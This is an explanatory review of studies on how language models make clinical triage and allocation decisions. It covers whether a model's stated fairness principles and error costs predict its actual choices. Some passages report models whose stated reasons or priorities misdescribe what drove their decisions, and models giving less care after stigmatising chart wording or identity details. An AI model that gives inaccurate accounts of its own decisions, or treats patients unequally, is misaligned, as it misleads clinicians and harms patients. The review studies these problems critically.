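The audits that found little difference between patients mostly tested race and sex, while the largest gaps in the table concern homelessness or insurance. Those labels carry practical information about a patient's life that is relevant to the questions with the biggest gaps (adherence, resources, where to send someone). Relevance could therefore explain much of the pattern that looks like discretion, but not all of it, since being transgender has no obvious bearing on whether a patient with a bowel complaint needs mental health care.

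The scale matters because an answer near its limit can't go much further in that direction. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, nine of the 17 configurations that ran the Q-Pain cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other patient could be offered one much more often. Eligibility scores may be steady for a similar reason, if most patients in the vignettes clearly qualify or clearly don't.

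Flip rates bring a different problem. Suppose a model recommends a drug to one group with probability p and to another with probability q, and each run is independent. Then

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

retest floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

flip rate − retest floor = (p − q)²

*Instability Floors* (2026) points out that an effect of identity adds only its square to the flip rate. If a model prescribes to 50% of one group and 60% of the other, the flip rate is 50% and the floor, the rate expected from the model's inconsistency alone, is 49%. The ten-point gap in treatment adds only one point. Discretionary decisions tend to have high floors. Young and Matthews cite measurements on one clinical agent that contradicted itself in 2.2% of repeated decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Raw flip rates would therefore make the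 drug decisions look more biased, even if identity affected neither kind of decision.

Most of the audits in the table avoid that problem by comparing averages, but averaging across models hides how much the models differ. Qwen produced most of the insurance gap, and Ernie's ratings of patients' needs varied with identity on 5 of 22 statements, while Baichuan's varied on 13. Discretion can't explain these differences, because all three models answered the same questions about the same patients.

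A fairer test would give the same models the same patients and answer scale, and vary only how much the rule leaves to the model's judgment. For trial screening, researchers could ask whether a patient is "able to comply", then replace that phrase with a written standard, such as having attended four of the last five appointments. Both versions would state the patient's attendance. If describing a patient as homeless lowered the rating under the vague wording but not under the exact one, the discretion left to the model would be the likely cause, and rewriting the criterion would be an easy fix.

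## Do a model's stated principles predict its decisions?

A model's stated priorities sometimes predict its medical decisions well and sometimes poorly. In the most detailed comparison, models' stated priorities matched between 24% and 60% of their own diagnostic decisions. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, however, most models described penalising past behaviour as unfair and also chose between the patients at random. Neither study concerned race or sex. No published study seems to have compared a model's stated principle of fairness between demographic groups with the same model's medical allocations, so nobody knows how well the principle predicts the allocations.

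### What a proper test needs

To test whether a principle predicts a model's decisions, a researcher asks the model to state the principle, works out what it implies for a set of cases, records what the model decides in those cases, and counts the matches. A mistake at any step can make the principle seem to predict decisions better or worse than it does.

The wording of the question affects which principle the model states. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less likely to call a patient "at fault" for missing out on a kidney than to call the same patient "responsible" for it, while people answered both questions alike. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) advises starting a new conversation for every question, because a model's later choices tend to fit a principle it has already stated in the same conversation. A hospital's triage prompt would not include that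 earlier statement.

Not every pledge implies a definite decision. A pledge to ignore race implies that a model should give the same recommendation for two versions of a case that differ only in race. But a pledge to decide on clinical need doesn't settle whom to choose when one patient is sicker and the other would gain more from treatment.

A match rate means little without a comparison. If a model puts 70% of patients at level 3, someone who guesses level 3 every time will be right 70% of the time without knowing the model's principles. Random variation also limits how high the match rate can go. If a model makes its usual choice in 90% of runs on every case, even a perfect account of its usual choices will match only 90% of its decisions.

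### An early attempt, with the principles named afterwards

In 2024, three models' choices between patients varied so much at random that no principle, stated or unstated, could have predicted them well. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) reports how GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which of two invented patients a doctor should see first. Each model went through the same 200 pairs three times. Kohane measured agreement between runs with kappa, which is 0 when answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The average kappa was 0.26 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude and −0.14 for GPT-4o, which was slightly worse than chance.

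Kohane then showed the models a list of allocation principles, drawn from Persad and colleagues, and asked which ones had guided their choices. All three models put favouring the worst off among their main principles, but they applied it differently. Choosing between a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4o and Claude picked the patient with cancer and cited the worst-off principle because they treated cancer as the more urgent threat. Gemini cited the same principle but picked the patient with Alzheimer's, because that patient was older. The models named their principles after choosing, so their answers explain their choices rather than predict them. Kohane notes that the models may just have picked plausible items from the list.

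Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, gave four models a standard psychological questionnaire about values 20 times each, and then gave them ethical dilemmas from primary care. Measuring values first is the right order for testing prediction, but the questionnaire covers general human values, not how to divide scarce treatment between patients.

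Newer models are more consistent, at least on ethical dilemmas. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 12 models for a recommendation on 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The dilemmas differed from Kohane's brief patient descriptions, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Still, these decisions are consistent enough that a stated principle could predict them.

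### How choices reveal a weighting

Economists distinguish between people's stated preferences, which are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences, which are the weightings of outcomes that best explain their choices. The idea of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s and 1940s, and researchers have since found that the two kinds of preference often differ. Research that Chandak and colleagues cite on physicians' values and clinical decisions reports that this is also true of doctors.

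Some researchers apply the term "revealed preference" to models only when the choice has a consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Medical studies can't meet that standard, because no patient gets the kidney or the diagnosis. They show how a model chooses in test cases, which is still closer to its use in a hospital than a general statement of its principles is.

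An invented example shows how a weighting turns into a decision. A model must recommend treating or not treating a patient who may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with a cost of 1. Failing to treat a sick patient is a missed disease, with a cost of r. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment has an expected cost of 1 − p and no treatment has an expected cost of p × r. Treatment is the better choice when

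p > 1 / (1 + r)

Suppose the model states that a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It should then recommend treatment for anyone whose probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. But its decisions look like those of someone who considers a missed disease only three times as bad, and who treats only above 1/4, or 25%. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the stated ratio gives a patient with a 15% chance of disease an expected harm of 0.85 with treatment and 1.5 without it, so the model should recommend treatment. Under the ratio that matches its decisions, the expected harm without treatment is only 0.45, so the model recommends against treatment.

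In the same example, how often the stated weighting matches the model's decisions depends on which patients the researcher chooses. The two weightings disagree only about patients between 9% and 25%. The stated weighting is wrong by a factor of more than three, but it would still match about 84% of the decisions if the patients were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and none of them if all the patients were between 10% and 20%.

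### Stated costs against fitted costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran this kind of comparison on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real data. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used probability models that clinicians had specified. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

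The researchers first gave each model a patient's details and asked how likely the patient was to have the condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked whether it could make a decision and, if so, what the decision was. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. A model might send a patient home because it treats missing the disease as a minor harm or because it rates the disease as unlikely, and the probability is needed to distinguish these explanations.

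The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If F is the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a false negative (a missed disease) and D the cost of deferring, the expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p) × F

rule out: p × M

defer: D

A perfectly consistent model would always take the cheapest action. Real models don't, so the researchers used a logit model, which makes cheaper actions more likely without making them certain:

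probability of an action = e^(−its expected cost) / sum of e^(−expected cost) over all three actions

A computer searches for the values of F, M and D that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between them are meaningful, because doubling both the costs and the randomness would not change the model's behavior.

The researchers obtained the stated costs by asking each model what the relative costs of the three outcomes should be, once for the condition in general and once for each patient in a sample. They then combined each set of costs with the model's own probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost for each patient, and counted how often the model had chosen it.

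| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

Models generally said a missed disease was worse, relative to a false positive, than their decisions implied. Asking about a particular patient made Llama's statements match its decisions more closely, but DeepSeek's less closely.

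Yamin and colleagues don't give a chance baseline, but one simple baseline is to pick one of the three actions at random, which would match a third of any model's decisions on average. The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted less than a third of its decisions, and DeepSeek's patient-specific costs predicted about a third.

#### How much of the gap is real?

The comparison favours fitted costs because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions used to test them. A fairer test would fit the costs to half of the decisions and predict the other half. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a test of this kind for choices outside medicine, about countries, animals, religions and policies. Rankings fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94% of its other choices on average, but nobody has shown that fitted diagnostic costs also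 predict new decisions. The advantage from reusing the data is probably small, since the method estimates only three numbers. Reusing the data also doesn't guarantee a better match, because the fitting maximises the probability of the observed decisions, not the number of exact matches. In the heart disease task, Llama's patient-specific costs matched 68.0% of its decisions, while its fitted costs matched only 49.5%.

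The diabetes task accounts for much of the difference in how well stated and fitted costs match the models' decisions. Averaged over the models, costs stated in general matched 29.0% of the diabetes decisions, while fitted costs matched 86.8%. The difference was between 14 and 25 percentage points in the other three tasks. It was largest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, where stated costs matched none of the decisions and fitted costs matched 98.6%.

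Deferral could explain such a result. A model should defer only if deferring has a lower expected cost than either diagnosis. If a false positive costs 1 and a missed disease costs 10, the better diagnosis has an expected cost of at most 10/11, or about 0.91, so a model whose stated cost for deferring is 1 should never defer. Yet Yamin and colleagues found that models deferred almost every time in some tasks. When a model always defers, stated costs that never justify deferral can't match any of its decisions. A fitted deferral cost of nearly zero will match all of them, but that fit may show only that the model gave every patient the same answer.

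The two deferral questions also differed. When asking for costs, the researchers described deferral as sending the patient for further tests, but when asking for decisions, they asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition. A model could answer "no" to the second question because the patient description was short, whatever cost it assigned to further tests. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompts.

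The prompt also asked what the costs of errors "should be" in a decision support system, so the answers are closer to recommendations than to descriptions of the model's own behaviour. That makes the study more relevant to stated principles, which are also claims about how to decide. A hospital that asked GPT-5 how to weigh errors, and assumed that the model itself weighed them that way, would often mispredict the model's decisions.

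The probabilities are a smaller concern for the fitted cost ratios, which typically changed by less than 2% when the researchers averaged five answers instead of using one. But a model's estimate for an individual patient typically moved by around ten percentage points when the researchers asked again. The patient at 15% in the invented example could easily get an estimate of 5% or 25% the second time, which could change the recommendation.

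### Telling a model which costs to use

A hospital may not care which costs a model states if it can give the model the right ones. Yamin and colleagues tested this by writing the three costs into the prompt and fitting the model's costs again. The cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tended to fall short and Llama tended to overshoot. The ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25.0% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so most often.

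The researchers also checked whether fitted costs could predict how much an instruction would help. They calculated how far the harm from wrong decisions, measured by the costs in the prompt, would fall if the model fully adopted those costs. The correlation between this predicted fall and the actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs that the model had actually adopted, so the first prediction was less accurate mostly because models adopted the prompt's costs only in part. The fitted costs helped to predict how behaviour would change, which is good evidence that they capture something real.

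When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate alongside the patient's details, the model deferred less, and its fitted costs changed even though the instruction never mentioned costs. Its decisions also became much more orderly, with the fitted costs matching between 85% and 100% of them. The weighting that researchers recover therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a hospital that rewrites its prompt may get a different weighting.

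Putting a model's own values in the prompt doesn't reliably make its choices follow them either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank 16 values, including justice and truthfulness, then showed them their rankings before giving them moral dilemmas. Many models, including the Claude family, followed their ranking less closely than when they weren't shown it. Earlier research they cite found sizeable gains with three values and small gains with six, so a short list may be easier for a model to follow.

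#### What this method could show about sex or race

Yamin and colleagues tested cost weights, not promises of fairness. Some of their patient descriptions included sex or ethnicity, but the study doesn't compare the fitted costs between groups. It therefore bears on impartiality only indirectly, by showing that a model's description of its priorities can be inaccurate even when the question is precise and numerical.

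The method could still help explain why a recommendation changes with the patient's sex, which paired audits leave open. The model may have estimated a different probability of disease, which is sometimes correct, or it may have given a different weight to missing the disease, which no rule of clinical need allows. Fitting the weights separately for women and men would distinguish these explanations. In another invented example, a model acts as if a missed disease were five times as bad as a false alarm in men and three times as bad in women. Its thresholds are 17% for men and 25% for women, so a man and a woman would get different recommendations even if the model estimates a 20% chance of disease for both.

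### When a statement is a better guide

How well a model's statements match its choices depends heavily on whether it may decline to state a preference. Mahajan and colleagues compared the stated value rankings of 24 models with their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When the models had to pick one of two values every time, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, going from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

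Stated preferences predicted the models' choices better when neutral answers were allowed, probably because a forced answer makes indifference look like a preference. The models chose a neutral answer in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some did so nearly every time. This left only the comparisons on which a model had a firm preference. More capable models also showed a closer match between stated preferences and choices when neutral answers were allowed, although only 16 models had the capability scores needed to test this.

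When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to nearly zero or below for many models. These models answered "depends" so often that few decisions remained to compare. A triage assistant has to assign each patient a level, so the forced-choice version is more realistic for a hospital. However, none of the dilemmas came from a medical allocation study, and the 16 values include justice only as a general ideal.

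Gu and colleagues also found a better match for fairness than for other subjects. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and compared the answers with choices in specific situations. Their deviation score is

deviation = |share choosing the principle in specific cases − share endorsing it in general|

If a model endorses equal shares in every paraphrase and chooses them in 80% of specific cases, the deviation is 0.20. The average deviation across all topics was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the five questions about equality and fairness, it was 0.20 and 0.25 respectively, the lowest of any topic for both models. These results suggest that the models' statements about fairness are among their more dependable ones, although Gu and colleagues emphasise how easily a small change of context alters a choice.

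Some of the deviations are hard to count as inconsistency. One general question was whether people value looks above money when choosing a partner, and in the specific ones the model chose a partner while playing Peter or Kate. Someone can believe that people value looks more without doing so themselves. Another general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. One of the specific cases raised the number sacrificed to two, so a reasonable person could answer it differently.

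The example closest to demographic impartiality is about gender. The researchers asked models whether they should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then asked them for "he" or "she" in sentences about a nurse and an engineer. This test resembles a paired audit, but no patient gains or loses anything from the answer. The fairness questions are about how to divide resources in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether a model would treat a Black patient and a white patient alike.

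### One principle, several rules

Even if a model kept a promise to decide justly, a hospital relying on it might not be able to predict its decisions. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two defensible actions, such as paying for a very expensive therapy or keeping the money for other patients. The researchers had labelled each action with the ethical principle it served, but they did not show the models these labels.

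Every model chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. The researchers divided justice into four rules: helping those in greatest need, correcting for disadvantage, sharing resources equally and producing the greatest overall benefit. The models mostly chose actions that shared resources equally, and less often chose those that put the neediest patients first or corrected for disadvantage. A doctor who hears a model endorse justice could therefore be wrong to expect it to favour the sickest patient.

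The study defines "equal shares" by whether a costly therapy takes up too much of a limited budget, so a model that turns down such a therapy may be favouring equality or may doubt that the therapy is worth the money. The study doesn't compare how many cases offered each version of justice with how often models chose it, so the mix of cases could also explain part of the pattern.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models favoured justice when a committee made the decision, and leaned towards the patient's wishes when an individual did. They call this an authority bias. This is hard to establish because the cases about justice nearly always involved a committee. Of the responses used for that comparison, 324 concerned committees, 27 medical teams and 6 individuals. Models may have chosen the patient's wishes less often in committee cases because justice was more often the alternative. Changing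 only the decision-maker in otherwise identical cases would show whether the bias exists.

The study's relevance to demographic impartiality depends entirely on what "justice" means. The researchers didn't ask the models to state a principle, ran each case only once, and didn't change a patient's race or sex while keeping the rest of the case the same.

Doctors disagree about which principle an action serves. Chandak and colleagues used labels recording which principles each action serves to estimate how much weight models give to four principles (respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly). When other physicians relabelled the actions without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels on average. With the new labels, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept the same order for all four.

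The study's estimates are more reliable for comparing models with doctors. With both sets of labels, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were the furthest from a panel of 25 American physicians. With the original labels, these three models and Kimi K2 gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, while the panel gave them 44%. In a retest, three models changed 3% of their recommendations when the researchers repeated the cases, under 9% when they reworded them and 23% when they reversed the ethical content. The recommendations therefore depended much more on the substance of a case than on its wording, a condition that must hold for a stated principle to predict them.

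### When the patient's identity changes the principle

A model might apply one principle to rich patients and another to poor ones. Researchers tested nine models for this with 100 clinical scenarios, each posing a yes-or-no choice between two conflicting ethical principles. Each model answered every scenario ten times with no identity details and ten times with each of 53 social and demographic descriptions, for a total of nearly half a million answers.

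Every model's choices changed when the descriptions appeared. Descriptions of high income made models more likely to choose the greatest total benefit and less likely to choose the patient's good or the avoidance of harm. Descriptions of marginalised groups made them more likely to favour the patient's own wishes. Choices of justice and the avoidance of harm changed least. Some models were more consistent than others, but none was consistent in every scenario.

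This study is directly relevant to impartiality because the researchers changed the patient's identity while keeping the dilemma the same. A model that applies the same principles to everyone should not give a patient's wishes more weight because the patient belongs to a marginalised group. The results don't show how many treatments would change, and with so many answers even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. The researchers inferred principles from the models' choices and did not ask the models to state any beforehand, so the study can show that a model's priorities depend on the patient, but not that the model contradicted principles it had stated.

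### The test that is still missing

The table shows what each study contributes to a test of demographic impartiality. None of them combines a question about principles of fairness with medical decisions in which race or sex varies.

| Study | Did it ask for a principle? | Medical decisions? | Did it vary race or sex alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Yes, the costs of errors | Yes | No |
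| Gu and colleagues | Yes, including fairness | No | Gender, in some questions |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Yes, fairness about past behaviour | Yes | No |
| Kohane | Only after the decisions | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| The 100 ethical dilemmas | No | Yes | Identity descriptions |
| *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* | No | Yes | Along with other traits |

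The GPT-5 audit in the last row, which found strong preferences by race and occupation, is close to the missing test. It could also have included separate conversations asking the same model whether race or occupation should decide between two patients with the same need and prognosis. An answer that neither should count would have contradicted thousands of the model's decisions. But if the answer had been that historically disadvantaged groups should have priority, many of those decisions would have matched it, and the hospital's objection would be to the principle itself.

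The audit also shows that checking only whether a model's outputs agree with each other can miss a bias they share. GPT-5 chose between patients and also gave each one a priority score. The chosen patient had the higher score in 95.1% of cases, because the scores and choices reflected the same preferences for race and status.

A complete test would ask the model about fairness in several wordings, allow "it depends" as an answer, and keep these questions separate from the decisions. It would then run paired cases and repeat some of them unchanged. The score should include the direction of any changes, because a model can follow its stated principle for most patients but not for one group.

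### Is a stated principle only another output?

A sceptic could argue that such a test isn't worth running because a model's statement that only clinical need should count is evidence only of how it answers questions about fairness. The model produces that statement in the same way as it produces a triage level, and it has no record of its past decisions unless someone puts them in the conversation. Its developers may also have trained it to give acceptable answers about fairness, and that training needn't affect how it rates a patient with chest pain.

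The poor results for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning support the sceptic, but a statement can predict decisions without coming from self-knowledge. The same training may have shaped both, in which case the statement will be informative about the decisions. This has to be tested, and the results differ by model and subject. Llama's stated costs matched its decisions about as well as its fitted costs did, and models' firm value preferences predicted their choices far better than their forced preferences did.

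To be useful, a statement also has to differ between models that behave differently. Suppose a hospital is considering ten models, three of which treat women worse than men. If all ten state that they ignore sex, the hospital's chance of picking a biased model stays at 30%. Now suppose that six of the seven fair models state this, but only one of the three biased models does. One of the seven models that make the statement is then biased (14%), compared with two of the three that don't (67%). Asking for the statement would help the hospital avoid a biased model, even if no model had any insight into its own decisions.

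Pledges of fairness probably resemble the first case more than the second. Most models give clinical need as their principle when asked, and in the kidney study nearly all of them gave answers opposing the use of past behaviour, including some that often used it in their decisions. More specific questions should distinguish between models better. A model's answer to "Should age count when two patients have the same prognosis?" or "Above what probability of a heart attack should a patient go to level 2?" implies particular decisions, which a researcher can compare with the ones the model makes.

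A model's stated principles can help an auditor interpret differences in how it treats patients, even if they don't predict its decisions. For example, a preference for younger patients violates some principles and follows from others, so the auditor can check it against the stated ones.

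## What carries identity into a decision, and do the model's reasons show it?

A recommendation can depend on who the patient is and still look clinically sound. The model may choose a diagnosis that is common in people of the patient's age and sex. It may also respond to a detail that is more common in one group than in another, or to notes in which a clinician expresses a low opinion of the patient. Models almost never cite gender or race as an influence when they give their reasons, but they sometimes mention the diagnosis or detail through which it affected the recommendation, and a clinician can check that.

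### The same headache with a different diagnosis

Young and Matthews suggested that models may attribute older women's chest pain to harmless causes. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found something similar for headaches in younger women. Wong gave three models the same complaint: two weeks of constant headache despite painkillers, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. Only the patient's age and sex changed. Each model answered each version 30 times, choosing between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

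| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap had vanished by age 65 in all three models, and by 38 in Claude. GPT's remaining gap at 38 could be chance.

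These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. A tumour can cause it, and so can a clot in the veins that drain the brain. The pressure can also rise for no identifiable reason, a condition called idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in all 30 responses about 25-year-old women and in 23 of the 30 about men of that age. Doctors usually treat IIH through outpatient appointments, so diagnosing it gives the model less reason to recommend the emergency room, an effect Wong calls diagnostic substitution.

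The gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare, which fits this explanation, but the diagnosis can't account for the whole gap. GPT diagnosed IIH in 20 of the 30 young women and 16 of the 30 young men. If that diagnosis alone had kept patients out of the emergency room, GPT would have sent 10 women and 14 men there, but it sent 2 women and 20 men. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old man and still sent 29 of the 30 to the emergency room. Wong attributes this to Claude also listing a possible tumour or other mass for 29 of the men. But Gemini mentioned a mass for 26 of the 30 young women and sent none of them.

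The prompt may have strengthened the effect, because it listed the diagnosis before the action. A model that answered in that order had already written "IIH" when it chose where to send the patient. Asking for the action first, or giving the model a fixed diagnosis, would show how much of the gap depends on the diagnosis.

The study also used only one description. Thirty repetitions show that the models respond reliably to it, but not how they would respond to other patients or complaints. No clinicians judged which emergency rate was right. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers for women also asked for urgent evaluation, so the three categories may exaggerate the difference in care. But severity scores would have hidden the difference almost completely, since every group averaged between 7 and 9 out of 10.

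### When a base rate should change the decision

Doctors are right to consider how common a disease is in patients like the one they are treating. Because IIH is more common in young women, a tumour is a less likely explanation for a young woman's headache than for a young man's. Suppose that in one city, 10 men and 10 women aged 25 develop these symptoms from a tumour each year, while 10 men and 70 women develop them from IIH. Ignoring other causes, the probability of a tumour is 10/20, or 50%, for a man and 10/80, or 12.5%, for a woman.

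Whether this should change the recommendation depends on r, how many times worse a missed tumour is than an unnecessary emergency visit. With r = 20, the threshold of 1 / (1 + r) is about 5%, so both patients should go. Sending only the man would be right if r were between 1 and 7, but that range is low for a missed brain tumour.

The example also leaves out two reasons for urgency in young women. IIH can permanently damage sight if doctors don't treat it promptly. Clots in the brain's veins are more common in young women than in young men, partly because of pregnancy and the contraceptive pill. A model that applies the base rate for IIH but overlooks the one for clots is using base rates selectively.

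Wong recommends separating urgency from diagnosis altogether. That goes too far, since a headache is urgent only because of what might be causing it. Basing urgency on the most dangerous plausible cause, even if another cause is more likely, would be more workable. Triage rules already do this for ectopic pregnancy, where the possibility alone is enough to assign level 2.

### Details that stand in for identity

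A proxy is a detail, such as a medication or an insurance status, that suggests a patient's identity without stating it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 possible proxies on GPT-4o-mini, using 220 visits from the public part of the Boston database. Each proxy had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For insurance, one sentence described comprehensive private cover, and the other described an uninsured patient who had delayed care because of the cost. The model assigned an ESI level with the favourable sentence, with the unfavourable one, and with neither.

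The two sentences led to significantly different average levels for three-quarters of the proxies, far more than chance would produce. For some proxies, both sentences moved the level in the same direction, so mentioning the topic seemed to matter more than what the sentence said about it.

Not all of these shifts are mistakes. A nurse would want to know that a patient left hospital within the past two weeks, or is afraid of a partner, and both details were on Zhang's list. Some pairs also differed in more than the proxy. The patient who came by car had recognised his symptoms promptly, while the one who came by ambulance had struggled to find transport.

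Ambulance arrival shows how a proxy can produce a racial gap. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients with the same ESI level to arrive by ambulance. GPT-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity, so it could favour white patients without using race at all. The size of the gap would be

average gap = effect of the proxy × difference in how common it is

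For instance, ambulance arrival might make the rating 0.2 of a level more urgent, and 40% of white patients might arrive that way compared with 30% of equally ill Black patients. The average gap would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 of a level. A proxy can therefore change individual patients' ratings considerably while barely changing the average gap between groups. Zhang showed that the model responds to the proxy and that the proxy differs by race, but didn't measure the resulting gap.

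When Lee and colleagues stated the patient's race, the same model rated Black patients as more urgent than white ones. The label and the proxy may therefore have opposite effects. A paired audit that swaps only the stated race would miss the proxy's effect.

### The wording of the notes

Sun and colleagues found in 2022 that, at one Chicago hospital, the odds of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant" or "agitated", in the record were about 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff then copy such terms from one note into the next, where later readers take them as established facts. A model that summarises or acts on the record receives the same descriptions.

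Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how nine recent models respond to language that expresses doubt about the patient, blame or contempt. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm, and then changed up to 21 phrases in each note to add this language. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Vital signs and test results stayed the same. The models chose between four plans, which the researchers scored 0, 50 or 100 according to how much each plan offered the patient.

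All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. Changing a single phrase shifted the decisions significantly, and more changes produced larger shifts. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and the reduction in care was largest for patients with fibromyalgia. In the most affected model for each condition, extended reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less.

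Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, gender and race, and found that these mattered far less than stigmatising wording. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because 10 of the 14 stigmatising versions changed at least four phrases, while changing a patient's identity altered only a few words.

Some of the rewritten phrases also changed the facts. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". An examination made difficult by severe pain became one in which the patient was uncooperative. A careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading the rewritten version. More intensive care also isn't always better, yet the highest-scoring plan for a sore knee was both an MRI and a referral for surgery. The study is good evidence that wording changes treatment, but weaker evidence that every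 change was an error.

### One added detail, checked against what happened next

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center comes closer to identifying errors, because the researchers knew which patients later deteriorated. Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine*, and UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The team used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose whom to treat first. With neutral information, all three picked the higher-risk patient well over half the time.

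The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and caused harm in every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies switched it in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

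Any added text can change the result of a close comparison, so comparing two wordings of the same detail is more informative. The stigmatising wording did more harm than the neutral one in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Here too, some pairs described different facts. One contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". But heroin use that day raises the risk of overdose and infection, so it is a poor reason to make the patient wait.

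The findings on race agree with the pain audit by Young and Matthews, in which no racial difference remained after full correction. Together with the results of Huang and colleagues, they suggest that a race label now affects many models' decisions less than the rest of the record does. Outcomes can still differ for Black and white patients because clinicians describe them differently in those records.

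### What the models' reasons left out

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) measured what influences which doctor a model recommends to a patient, and checked whether the model's stated reasons disclose those influences. Their results concern bias between doctors, not between patients. Six small open models and GPT-4o-mini chose from five invented family doctors, whose names, ratings, fees and other attributes varied at random. The models named a doctor and then gave a reason of one or two sentences.

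A woman's name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, against an average of 20%. Hispanic, South Asian and Black names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white names, while East Asian names made no clear difference. Names within the same group also had different effects, so these figures may partly reflect the particular names used.

Gillani and Baig compared the attributes by each one's largest effect as a share of the total, about 83 points. Gender accounted for 2.5 points (3.0%) and ethnicity for 2.9 points (3.5%). Of 21,143 coded reasons, at most 0.03% (about six) mentioned gender, and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity. Patients' ratings of the doctor accounted for 37.7% of the total and appeared in 57% to 91% of reasons, depending on the model.

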